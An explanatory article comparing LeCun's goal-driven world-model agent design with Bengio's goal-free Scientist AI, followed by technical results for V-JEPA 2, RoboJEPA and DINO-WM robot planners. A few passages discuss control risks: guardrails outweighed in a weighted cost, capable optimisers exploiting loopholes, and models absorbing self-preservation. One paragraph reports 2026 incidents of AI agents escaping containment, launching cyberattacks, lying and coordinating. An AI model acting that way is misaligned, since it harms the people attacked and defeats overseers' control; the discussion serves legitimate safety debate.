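# World models for planning and world models without goals: what objective-driven and non-agentic AI designs share

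## Two programmes that start from a learned world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen, or what is true, given what is known. Some world models, called action-conditioned, also take a proposed action as input and predict its result. Psychologists have discussed internal models of the world since Kenneth Craik's work in 1943, and control engineers have used equations since the 1950s to compute a machine's next state from its present state and a proposed action. Neural networks that learn such models from data followed in the early 1990s. Learning them from video, which contains much irrelevant detail, has proved much harder.

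Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio have research programmes that put a learned world model at the centre of advanced AI. Much of what each wants to build is a system for prediction, but they disagree about whether it should have goals. LeCun wants to connect the model to a cost function and a planner so that the system can act. Bengio, who created the nonprofit LawZero to pursue his approach, wants to keep the model free of goals, so that it answers questions and people decide what to do with the answers. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning, and Bengio commented on the manuscript in which LeCun set out his design.

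### Predicting a result and choosing an action

An action-conditioned model of a car entering a bend takes the current state of the car and the road, and a proposed speed and steering angle, and predicts the state a moment later. It might predict that the car holds its lane at one speed and skids at a higher one. In symbols, s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t)), where s is the state and a is the action. The model predicts the result of any action it is given, but it does not rank the actions.

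To choose actions, a system needs a cost and a planner as well as a predictor. The cost is a number that measures how undesirable a predicted outcome is, and the planner searches for the actions whose predicted outcome has the lowest cost. A commuter and a stunt driver can use the same predictor, but a skid has a high cost for the commuter and a low cost for the stunt driver. An insurer who only wants to know how likely the skid is needs neither a cost nor a planner. When all three parts are connected to the steering wheel, they form an agent, which is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it has been given or has come to prefer. A system that predicts or explains without preferring any outcome is non-agentic.

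### LeCun's 2022 design

The fullest statement of the agent-building programme is LeCun's (2022) *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper without experiments. LeCun uses driving to explain why an agent benefits from a world model. A self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of trials to discover that taking a turn too fast ends badly, whereas a person can foresee this from an intuitive grasp of physics. He proposes an agent with six modules and assumes that all of them are differentiable. A computer can therefore calculate how a small change in one module's output would change the final cost, and improve a plan by adjusting it in the direction that lowers the cost.

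The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor readings. It contains an encoder, a network that turns raw input such as video frames into a representation. A representation is a set of numbers that describes only the relevant parts of the input.

LeCun calls the world model the most complex piece of the architecture. It fills in facts that perception missed and predicts future states, either as the world would evolve by itself or as it would respond to a sequence of actions. He proposed building it with the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network trained to predict an abstract representation of missing or future data instead of the data itself. Suppose that x is a video clip of a car approaching a fork in the road and y is the clip of what follows. A model that predicted y pixel by pixel would have to predict every detail of the roadside trees.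 In a JEPA, two encoders reduce the clips to representations, s_x and s_y, which hold information such as the car's position, direction and speed, and a predictor estimates s_y from s_x. The first clip does not show which branch the car will take, so the predictor also receives an unobserved (latent) variable z, which might be 0 for left and 1 for right. Training reduces the distance between the predicted and actual representations, D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)).

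On its own, that instruction has a useless solution in which both encoders output the same constant for every clip and the error is zero. LeCun therefore adds further requirements. Each representation must carry as much information as possible about its clip, and z must carry as little as possible, since a predictor that received the whole answer through z could copy it. A drawback of the design is that a JEPA cannot easily turn its prediction back into video or anything else a person could inspect.

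The cost module assigns each actual or predicted state a number, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), which LeCun calls energy and likens to discomfort. Designers write the intrinsic cost, IC, by hand, and learning must never alter it, or the agent could drift towards bad behaviour. For a robot, it might cover overloaded limbs, low energy reserves, or the pain of people nearby. The other part, TC, is the critic, a trained network that estimates future intrinsic cost so that the agent can take it into account without simulating that far ahead. The critic is trained on stored states to match the intrinsic cost recorded some time after each one. Both IC and TC are weighted sums of smaller terms, and LeCun places the safety guardrails among the terms of IC.

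The actor plans by proposing sequences of actions and improving them, then sends the chosen action to the motors. The short-term memory stores real and imagined states with their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task, mainly by setting subgoals and adjusting the weights in the cost. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it could learn to break a complex task into subgoals. He also warns against letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways, since that could make the agent's basic drives, including its guardrails, hard to control.

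### One decision, from camera to steering wheel

In the example of the car approaching the fork, this agent is driving and its destination is down the right-hand branch. The encoder turns the camera images into a state, s(0), and the cost module records how bad that state is. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a(0) to a(T), which in this case are wheel angles that happen to lead left. The world model runs the sequence forward, computing each state from the previous state and action. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores. The total is high because the car ends up heading away from its destination, so the actor looks for a sequence with a lower total. Where the cost changes smoothly with the actions, the actor can adjust the wheel angles using the gradient of the cost, computed back through the model. There may be no smooth path between left and right, and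 for such choices LeCun allows other methods, such as searching a tree of options. Once the actor finds a plan with a low total, it sends only the first action, or the first few, to the wheels. The memory stores the states and costs, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle begins again.

Control engineers call this routine model-predictive control. The system plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, then observes and plans again. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) say the main difference from the classical version is that the agent learns its world model. They also contrast the routine with reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from the environment and the system has to try actions to find out what it is. In LeCun's design, the agent has access to its cost function and can apply it to states it has only predicted.

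LeCun calls this deliberate routine Mode-2. It is slow, so he adds Mode-1, in which a policy network maps the state directly to an action. Engineers can train the policy network to reproduce the plans that Mode-2 found, and a practised skill then runs without using the world model or the cost.

The branch taken at the fork is a latent variable when the model predicts another car's path and an action when the agent drives. LeCun sees "no conceptual difference" between latent variables and actions. The actor has to explore both, trying different actions to find the one that best meets the agent's objectives and different values of the latent variable to cover what might plausibly happen. In theory, at least, a world model used only for prediction is therefore similar to one used for planning.

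Most of what such an agent learns also has little to do with its goals. Dawid and LeCun estimate that a system gets millions of bits of information from each training example when it predicts hidden parts of its input, 10 to 10,000 bits from each when it learns from human labels, and a few bits from some examples when it learns from rewards. LeCun therefore expects one generic world model to serve many tasks, with a small portion of its parameters adjusted for each.

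Two features of the design complicate this picture. First, the system may need to act to get some of its training data. LeCun distinguishes several ways of learning about the world, from passively watching video, to watching another agent act, to acting and observing the results, and he calls it an open question how much a system can learn without acting. Second, he notes that the gradient of the cost function can be passed back through the world model for learning as well as for planning. A world model trained partly in that way would reflect the agent's preferences as well as how the world works.

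### Scientist AI and the three pillars of agency

Bengio's programme keeps the world model and leaves out the cost and the actor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. Their case for its safety divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) contrasts a scale, which can only display a weight, with a language model that can send emails and execute code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal; a chess engine has it because it prefers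 winning to losing. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Scientist AI pursues intelligence and limits the other two. It outputs probabilities, and its training is meant never to reward it for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues think that eliminating any one pillar would avert most risks of losing control, but they restrict two as a precaution because agency is hard to rule out completely.

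The two programmes mean slightly different things by a world model. LeCun's predicts the next state as a set of numbers. The one in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* produces statements about cause and effect, in ordinary or formal language, and weighs rival theories by their Bayesian posterior probabilities, which combine a prior with the available data. People should be able to read and question those theories. The programmes therefore share a function that a world model performs, but one laboratory might not be able to use the other's model.

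### "The exact opposite": the exchange of February 2026

LeCun was already calling his programme objective-driven AI in his lecture slides (LeCun, 2024), where he also faulted large language models for their limited grasp of how the world works. The name became a point of dispute in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to Aktagon's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Bengio proposed systems whose predictions take no account of their consequences, with humans deciding how to use them. LeCun, whom Panda (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, identifies as executive chairman of AMI Labs, also spoke at the summit. He answered Bengio in a post reproduced in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), writing that his recommendation was "the exact opposite of Yoshua's" and that AI systems should have goals.

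LeCun argues that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He considers language models unsafe because they have no objective and only emulate the people who wrote their training text. He thinks a system that can only fulfil the goals people give it, within safety guardrails, would be controllable by design.

Bengio wants to separate an AI's goals from its understanding altogether because, he argues, nobody knows how to make sure the goals are the intended ones. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he traced current misbehaviour to goals "that we did not put in". In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), he took the laws of physics as his model, since they predict what will happen but contain no goals. He told Fortune (2026) that he was now very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals.

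LeCun and Bengio agree on more than the post suggests. LeCun says they both regard language models as intrinsically unsafe. Both blame imitation for this. Bengio and colleagues devote part of their paper to the danger that a system trained on human text picks up human aims, such as self-preservation, along with human knowledge.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what "objective" means. Every trained network has a training objective, including Scientist AI, whose objective Bengio and colleagues describe as Bayesian, with a single correct probability for each query. That differs from preferring one state of the world to another. In their example, a classifier rewarded only for giving accurate probabilities has no goal in their sense, but it has a preference if its designers arbitrarily count one class double. LeCun's claim that nothing useful happens without an objective is correct about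 training but much harder to defend about preferences over outcomes, since his own world model learns by reducing prediction error and would be useful to an insurer even without a cost module.

The remaining disagreement is over whether people can control a planner through its cost. LeCun argues, with good reason, that an explicit cost that designers wrote and locked is easier to examine than any drives a language model absorbed from text. But his published design does not fully justify the phrase "by construction". The planner applies the guardrails to predicted states, so a harm that the world model fails to predict adds nothing to the cost. In the 2022 paper the guardrails are terms in a weighted sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh them, whereas the 2026 post describes constraints that the system must obey. In Mode-1, the agent acts without computing the cost of its options.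 Bengio and colleagues object more generally that people cannot write down what they find unacceptable without leaving loopholes, and that a capable optimiser will find those loopholes.

Bengio's approach also has gaps. Perfect training would reach the single correct probability, but a real network only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues claim hard safety guarantees only in the limit of growing computing power. And even if the model has no goals, the person using it can still use it to pursue their own.

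Later in 2026, AI agents escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks in a series of incidents. Bengio's post of 11 September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, treated these as cases of misalignment, in which agents worked towards goals that nobody had specified. *I think he's completely deluded* (Constantin, 2026) reported that LeCun, in an interview with Fortune, blamed leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test agents. The two explanations are compatible, since a leak would explain how an agent got out and misalignment would explain why it tried to.

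### Dual use, and three questions for every case

Research is dual-use here if it can serve both agents and non-agentic systems, although the term usually refers to technology with both civilian and military applications. The two designs suggest that such research is common. Removing the cost, the actor and the configurator from LeCun's agent leaves an encoder and a predictor. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding back what happened. The extra machinery is a scaffold, which is ordinary code that selects the questions for a model and handles its answers.

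How far this holds in practice depends on details that design papers leave out, and three questions bring them into view.

The first is what the builders reused. They may have kept a trained network with its parameters frozen, retrained it, or borrowed only the method. These are very different degrees of sharing. Anyone with the right hardware can run a frozen network that a laboratory has released, but someone who borrows only the method must still train a network from scratch.

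The next question is what data, compute and code they had to add. A planner built on a video model would likely need recordings that pair actions with their results, a way to feed actions into the predictor, a cost function and a search procedure. An agent built on Scientist AI may need little more than the scaffold. If the additions are small, keeping a model free of goals protects against goals arising in training but does little to stop somebody from adding one afterwards.

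Improving the shared world model for one use may not improve it for the other. Errors in the model can cause both wrong plans and wrong answers, but a JEPA's encoder can lower its prediction error by discarding things that are hard to predict, and some of those things may matter to a planner. In other cases, better prediction helps both uses. More accurate estimates of harm make Scientist AI a better check on other systems, and would also make it a more capable agent if someone placed it in a scaffold.

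## V-JEPA 2: a video predictor that became a robot planner

V-JEPA 2 is a video model that Meta's research laboratory FAIR released in June 2025, with LeCun among its authors. Assran, Bardes and colleagues describe in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) how they developed it in two stages. They first built a system that fills in missing parts of videos and has no goals. They then froze part of that system and added what it needed to control a robot arm. The paper therefore covers the change from a non-agentic predictor to an agent, and it gives figures for most of what the change required. Meta had the agent in mind from the beginning, and its *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) describes the model as a step towards "building useful AI agents that can operate in the physical world".

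### Stage one: filling in missing video

A training example is a short clip, in most of the training 16 frames covering four seconds. The software cuts the clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and drops some of them. The encoder receives the blocks that remain and outputs a vector, or list of numbers, for each. The predictor receives these vectors together with markers that show where the missing blocks were, and it estimates a vector for each missing block. Training reduces this error:

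L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ is the set of markers. Ē is a second copy of the encoder, whose output serves as the correct answer. The bars with a subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers. Only the missing blocks count towards the error.

Assran and colleagues used two devices to keep the encoder from giving every clip the same representation. The first is the stop-gradient, written sg, which makes training treat the answers as fixed, so the system cannot lower its error by changing the answers to suit its predictions. The second is that the weights of Ē are a moving average of the encoder's weights. At each step, Ē keeps 99.925% of its old values and takes 0.075% from E, so the answers drift slowly while the encoder learns to predict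 them. In his 2022 design, LeCun had called for explicit terms that keep information in the representations, but this loss has none. The moving average may not be essential either. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) found that a small, low-compute teacher network with frozen weights can supply the answers instead, and that the result is better for the same amount of computing.

The largest encoder has one billion parameters and the predictor has 22 million, so the encoder holds nearly all of what the system learns. The training set contains 22 million samples, mostly YouTube videos. It also includes smaller collections of tutorials and of people handling objects, and a million still images, each repeated to form a clip.

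None of this material came with actions, goals or rewards, but much of it shows people pursuing goals. The researchers split the largest YouTube collection into 316 million scenes and kept the 115 million that most resembled four existing datasets of human activity, including one of people cooking. Training on it is closer to watching other agents act than to watching natural events, two of the ways LeCun describes of learning about the world.

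The finished encoder was useful without a planner. Assran and colleagues froze it and trained small classifiers on its output. One recognised hand movements in the Something-Something v2 dataset with 77.3% accuracy. Another used kitchen videos to predict what the cook would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged across action types, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. They also connected the encoder to a language model that answers questions about videos.

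### Stage two: learning what actions do

The stage-one predictor can estimate what is missing from a video, but it doesn't take a robot's movements as input. In the second stage, which produced V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new action-conditioned predictor, with about 300 million parameters, to replace the first.

The training data came from Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka Panda arm by remote control. Each frame comes with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. The researchers defined an action as the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. They call the data unlabelled because they used no rewards, task descriptions or records of whether an attempt succeeded, and they trained on failures as well as successes. Unlike internet video, however,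 the recordings include numerical data on the robot's movements.

The new predictor receives the frames, gripper states and actions so far and predicts the representation of the next frame. Its loss combines the L1 error of predictions made from real frames with the error after two steps, when the predictor uses its own first prediction as input for the second. The second error prepares it for planning, when no real future frames are available. The encoder handles each frame separately, as a still image, so the new predictor has to learn from the robot data how scenes change over time.

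| | Stage one | Stage two |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 1 million hours of video, plus images | Under 62 hours of robot video |
| Networks trained | Encoder (1 billion parameters) and predictor (22 million) | New predictor (300 million) |
| Training steps | 252,000 | 94,500 |
| Samples per step | 3,072 | 256 |
| Samples processed, with repeats | About 774 million | About 24 million |

Stage one used more than 16,000 times as many hours of video as stage two, but it processed only about 30 times as many samples, because stage two went over the same recordings hundreds of times. The figure of 62 hours for stage two may be an overestimate. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) put it at about 26 hours in *RoboJEPA*, a later project with some of the same researchers.

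Assran and colleagues estimated that training the encoder on long, high-resolution clips throughout would have taken one graphics processor roughly 60 years. They instead used short, low-resolution clips until the last 12,000 steps, which cut the time by a factor of 8.4, to about seven years. They give no figure for stage two, but it probably took a small fraction of that time because it used fewer samples and left the largest network unchanged.

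To see what the new predictor had learned, the researchers trained a separate decoder that turns representations back into rough images. They gave the predictor the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. The predicted cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed where it was when the gripper was open.

This predictor is still non-agentic, and Zholus and colleagues call their own version "goal-agnostic". It still lacked a cost and a planner.

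### A photograph as the goal

To give V-JEPA 2-AC a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as the gripper holding the cup. The frozen encoder turns the photograph into a representation, z_g. The cost of a sequence of actions is then the distance between the outcome that the model predicts and the photograph:

Energy(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

Here s is the current state of the gripper, z is the representation of the current camera image, and T is the horizon, the number of steps the planner looks ahead. A low energy means the model predicts that the scene will end up looking like the photograph.

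This energy function is much simpler than LeCun's 2022 version and has no critic or guardrail terms. A person's hand in the robot arm's path affects the energy only by making the predicted image more or less like the goal image.

People also wrote this formula by hand after training. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports that the same is true of the planning cost in every joint-embedding world model deployed so far. It proposes an alternative called S-JEPA, in which the training objective is also the planning cost. The model scores an action by how likely the goal image would be as its result. Turning the predictor into a planner would then require adding only a goal image and a way to search.

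V-JEPA 2-AC searches for actions with the cross-entropy method, a procedure from the 1990s that uses the energy of each candidate but no gradient. The planner draws random candidate actions from a bell curve, runs the predictor on each and computes the energies. It keeps the few candidates with the lowest energy, moves the centre of the bell curve to their average, and sets its width to match their spread. After several rounds the candidates cluster around a good action, and the planner returns the final average. In most of the robot trials it drew 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, kept the best 10 each time and looked one step ahead, so choosing each movement took 8,000 predictions.

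The robot carries out that movement and then plans again from a new picture, as in LeCun's Mode-2.

### One planning round with small numbers

The encoder describes each frame with about 360,000 numbers. Suppose instead that it used two, with the current image at (0, 0) and the goal photograph at (6, 4). The predictor has learned that each centimetre the gripper moves right adds 1 to the first number, and each centimetre it moves down adds 1 to the second. If the gripper moves 2 cm right and 5 cm down, the predicted image is (2, 5), and its energy is |2 − 6| + |5 − 4| = 5.

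The planner draws five candidates per round, keeps the best two and runs two rounds. Negative numbers mean left or up.

| Round one: movement | Energy | Round two: movement | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | **5** | (5, 5) | **2** |
| (−3, 1) | 12 | (4, 2) | 4 |
| (5, 1) | **4** | (2, 3) | 5 |
| (0, −4) | 14 | (6, 3) | **1** |
| (1, −1) | 10 | (3, 6) | 5 |

The best two movements in round one are (2, 5) and (5, 1). Their average is (3.5, 3), and their standard deviations are 1.5 and 2, so the second round draws its candidates from a narrower curve around that point. The best two in round two are (5, 5) and (6, 3). Their average, (5.5, 4), has a predicted energy of 0.5, and the planner sends this movement to the arm.

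Suppose the arm moves a little less than predicted and the next camera image is (4.5, 3.5). The distance to the goal is then 2 instead of the predicted 0.5. The planner starts again from the new image and looks for a movement close to (1.5, 0.5). Frequent replanning lets a robot succeed even when its predictor is somewhat wrong.

If the photograph had been (−3, 1), the same encoder, predictor and search would have moved the arm left, because the second candidate in round one would have had an energy of zero.

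### Trials on two robot arms

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid data. Each robot had one ordinary camera, and the model received no further training. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned from demonstrations to map camera images directly to actions. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and for this comparison it was trained further on all of Droid. In the second laboratory they also tested Cosmos, a seven-billion-parameter video generator trained on 20 million hours of video. They used Droid to adapt it to robot actions. Cosmos used the same search method as V-JEPA 2-AC, but with its own predictions and representation of the goal image.

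The table gives success rates over ten trials. Where there are two numbers, they are for the first and second laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos (second laboratory only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 20%, 10% | 70%, 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0%, 0% | 30%, 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 20%, 10% | 90%, 60% | not reported |
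| Move while holding a box | 70%, 70% | 80%, 70% | not reported |
| Pick up and place a cup | 20%, 10% | 80%, 80% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10%, 10% | 80%, 50% | 0% |

V-JEPA 2-AC had the best average on every task that involved an object. Its lead was large on tasks with the cup, but Octo was nearly as good at moving the box, and Cosmos matched V-JEPA 2-AC at grasping the box. Each result comes from ten trials, so one lucky or unlucky attempt changes it by ten percentage points.

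V-JEPA 2-AC picked up the box and placed it in 13 of 20 trials but grasped it in only 5 of 20 when grasping was the whole task. Chance may explain part of the difference, and so may the three photographs the researchers supplied as subgoals for pick-and-place: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner used four steps for the first, ten for the second and four for the third. In LeCun's design, the configurator chooses the subgoals.

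Planning was slow with both models. On the same graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, and Cosmos took four minutes even though it considered only 80 candidates per round. At those speeds, a pick-and-place attempt takes about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC is faster mostly because it predicts a representation instead of generating video.

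Assran and colleagues describe three main limits. One is sensitivity to the camera's position. The model has to infer from the image which way "left" and "forward" are for the robot, and the robot's base is often out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand and used the one that worked best. For real movements of about 5 cm, the movements the model inferred were off by about 1.6 cm. The error was mostly a rotation that grew steadily as the camera moved around the table. The researchers suggest a robot could correct it by making random movements and comparing them with what the model inferred, but they did not do this in their trials.

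A second limit is how far ahead the model can plan. Prediction errors accumulate with every step and the number of possible plans grows exponentially, which is why pick-and-place needed intermediate photographs. A third limit is that goals are given as photographs, when words would often be easier.

### Who supplied what

Assran and colleagues reused the trained encoder with its weights unchanged. This is the strongest kind of sharing, but it covers less than the phrase "a video predictor that became a planner" suggests. In LeCun's terms, the planner kept the perception module but used a new world model trained on robot data. The goal-free predictor helped train the encoder in stage one but took no part in controlling the robot.

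The encoder gave the planner a compact description of each scene. The distance between two of these descriptions reflects more than differences in individual pixels, which makes the energy useful for comparing movements. The model learned the effects of movements from the robot recordings. The photograph specified the goal, the energy formula scored possible movements against it, and the cross-entropy method used those scores to choose a movement.

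The additions that turned V-JEPA 2 into a robot planner were modest for a well-equipped laboratory: under 62 hours of public recordings, a predictor less than a third the size of the encoder, an energy function that fits on one line, and a standard search algorithm. The planner also relied on a hand-picked camera position and photographs of intermediate goals.

The paper has no experiment that isolates how much of the robot's success came from the million hours of video. The most direct test would be to train the same predictor on top of a different encoder, or one trained only on Droid, and use the same energy function and planner. Another would be to repeat the robot trials with encoders that were smaller or had seen less video. Assran and colleagues found that larger encoders and more video improved the recognition of objects and actions, but they did not make these comparisons on the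 robot.

The paper also does not vary the hours of robot data, so it cannot show whether 20 hours would have been enough or 600 would have helped. It does not compare the new predictor with one that started from the stage-one predictor's weights, either.

The complete V-JEPA 2-AC system worked better than both baselines in the trials, but these comparisons do not show which part was responsible. Octo has different training data and a different network, and it lacks a planner. Cosmos does plan, but its representation, predictor and pretraining are different, and it evaluated a tenth as many candidates.

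### V-JEPA 2.1 changes the encoder

In March 2026, an overlapping team at Meta published *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026), which provided one of the missing comparisons. The original encoder was good at recognising what happened in a video but poor at recording exactly where things were. The team traced this weakness to the loss, which measured error only on the missing blocks. The loss did not reward the encoder for storing local detail about the visible blocks, so the encoder could use their vectors to summarise the whole scene.

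They solved this by also counting errors on the visible blocks, with more weight on blocks close to a gap. In tests on a smaller version of the encoder, this captured more of the spatial detail a robot needs, raising the score for labelling the regions of an image from 22.2 to 33.8 out of 100. But it made the encoder worse at recognising what people were doing, lowering accuracy on Something-Something v2 from 72.8% to 62.5%. The team recovered most of the loss by applying the training objective to several intermediate layers of the encoder as well as the last. They then added many more still images, treated images and videos separately, and enlarged the encoder to two billion parameters. The finished model was better than V-JEPA 2 on both kinds of test, and its error in estimating depth fell by about half.

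They then trained a predictor on Droid using the same code and design as before, and tried it on a cup.

| Encoder | Candidates, rounds, horizon | Reach | Grasp | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 800, 10, 1 step | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 800, 10, 1 step | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 300, 15, 8 steps | 100% | 80% | 80% |

Mur-Labadia and colleagues report a 20% improvement in grasping, but half of that depends on changing the planner. With the same planner settings, the new encoder gained one success in ten trials. The longer planning horizon may still count as a benefit of the encoder, since they found that V-JEPA 2 got worse when it planned further ahead, although they give no figure. Pick-and-place did not improve. The remaining failures came from the gripper closing too early or opening slightly on the way, and better spatial detail did not prevent them.

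Improvements in planning and in pure prediction were only loosely related. At the same size as its predecessor, the new encoder scored 38.4 at anticipating a cook's next action, slightly below the predecessor's 39.7. Only the larger version did better, at 40.8.

Other groups have found that video pretraining does not always help with control. *DUET-DINO* (2026) compared predictors built on V-JEPA 2 with predictors built on DINOv3, an encoder trained mainly on still images, and the DINOv3 versions performed better. One reason was that the V-JEPA 2 version underestimated how much the scene would change in the view from a camera on the robot's wrist.

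*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports more discouraging results. It tested predictors built on DINOv2 and on three generations of V-JEPA in two simulated settings, and measured how much worse the actions they ranked highest were than the best ones available. In Push-T, where the task is to push a block into place, every predictor ranked actions worse than a random ordering. In MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the same was true of all but the one built on first-generation V-JEPA, and even that one ranked doing nothing highest in 743 of 750 situations. These were new predictors trained for the comparison, so the result does not contradict the success of V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms, but it shows that a good video encoder does not guarantee a good planner.

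Tests on a humanoid robot also showed that a model can predict more accurately but control the robot less well. *ω-0* (2026) uses a frozen V-JEPA encoder to interpret the current camera image. A version with an encoder from the video generator Wan reconstructed future representations more accurately in offline tests, but the robot performed its tasks better with V-JEPA.

### RoboJEPA changes the predictor

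Zholus and colleagues took the opposite approach in October 2026. They kept the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder frozen and trained predictors on top of it, ranging from 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They used 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Several cameras often recorded the same movements, so the video covered 6,692 hours of action, still more than a hundred times what V-JEPA 2-AC had.

Prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors at 4 and 8 billion. The encoder mattered here too. In experiments early in the project, predictors improved predictably with scale when built on V-JEPA 2.1 but not when built on V-JEPA 2. A better goal-free encoder therefore made it more worthwhile to scale up the action-conditioned predictor, a benefit that the small cup trials could not have revealed.

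Lower prediction error usually meant better planning. An important exception was a simulated task in which the arm had to go around a kitchen appliance to reach its goal. Predictors trained to look two steps ahead did not improve reliably with size, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. When the researchers finished the training with ten-step predictions, performance rose with compute as expected. The models had to predict accurately as far ahead as the planner needed to look. Pushing an object to a target was harder still, and no model managed it with less than about 10²² operations of training.

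On a real Franka arm, RoboJEPA's largest model received only one photograph, showing the final result. It succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. V-JEPA 2-AC achieved 80% on the last task with a cup, but it also had two intermediate photographs to guide it. The task was much harder without this human help, though the setups also differed in other ways.

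The largest RoboJEPA run, which trained an action-conditioned predictor, probably took more computing than all of V-JEPA 2's goal-free pretraining. The run took 9.5 × 10²² operations. V-JEPA 2's seven processor-years of pretraining come to about 7 × 10²², even at the processor's theoretical maximum speed of about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Zholus and colleagues also found that their models were close to the limit of what the robot data could teach them. They expect further progress to depend on more varied recordings of robots in action, which video without actions cannot replace.

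## DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and LeWAM: whether a better predictor makes a better planner

Much of the video that trained V-JEPA 2's encoder shows people at work, so its features may have suited a robot from the start. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test of how far goal-free learning carries over to control, because it builds a planner on an encoder whose training included no motion. LeWorldModel and LeWAM, two small systems from 2026, instead learn their features from recordings of the task itself, including the actions. LeCun co-authored DINO-WM and LeWorldModel.

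### DINO-WM: planning with features from still images

The encoder is DINOv2, which learned from 142 million still images without labels. It divides a picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and outputs 384 numbers for each, or about 75,000 per frame. Zhou and colleagues froze it and trained an action-conditioned predictor with about 19 million parameters. In three of the six test tasks, the predictor receives the last three frames and the actions taken, and predicts the features of the frame five actions later. In the other three, it receives only the latest frame. Its loss is

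L = ‖p(E(o), φ(a)) − E(o′)‖²

where o stands for the recent camera images, a for the actions, o′ for the next image, E for DINOv2, φ for a small network that encodes actions, and p for the predictor. Because E never changes, the two networks cannot lower the error by giving every image the same representation.

The recordings contained no rewards or goals, and for most tasks they showed random movements. For Push-T, the block-pushing task, Zhou and colleagues replayed expert demonstrations with added noise. DINO-WM plans the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC, with a goal image and the cross-entropy method.

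The DINO-WM paper compares its model with three world models that normally learn from rewards, giving them the same reward-free recordings. The table shows success rates over 50 trials on four tasks. For moving a rope and gathering loose particles, it shows the remaining distance from the target shape over ten trials, so lower is better.

| Model | Maze | Wall with a door | Two-joint arm | Push-T | Rope | Particles |
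|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.52 | 1.21 |
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% | 0.41 | 0.26 |

DINO-WM was far ahead on every task that involved touching objects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TD-MPC2, which relies on rewards to shape its representation and had none here. But it shows that features learned without a task can support a planner better than features that depend on a missing reward.

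Zhou and colleagues then tried replacing the encoder with a ResNet trained to classify photographs, R3M (trained on videos of people handling objects), or DINOv2's single-vector summary of the whole image. They also decoded each model's predictions into images and used the LPIPS score to measure how different these looked from the real ones.

| Encoder | Push-T: image error | Push-T: success | Wall: image error | Wall: success |
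|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.063 | 20% | 0.002 | 12% |
| R3M | 0.045 | 42% | 0.008 | 34% |
| DINOv2, one vector | 0.039 | 44% | 0.004 | 58% |
| DINOv2, patches | 0.007 | 90% | 0.0016 | 96% |

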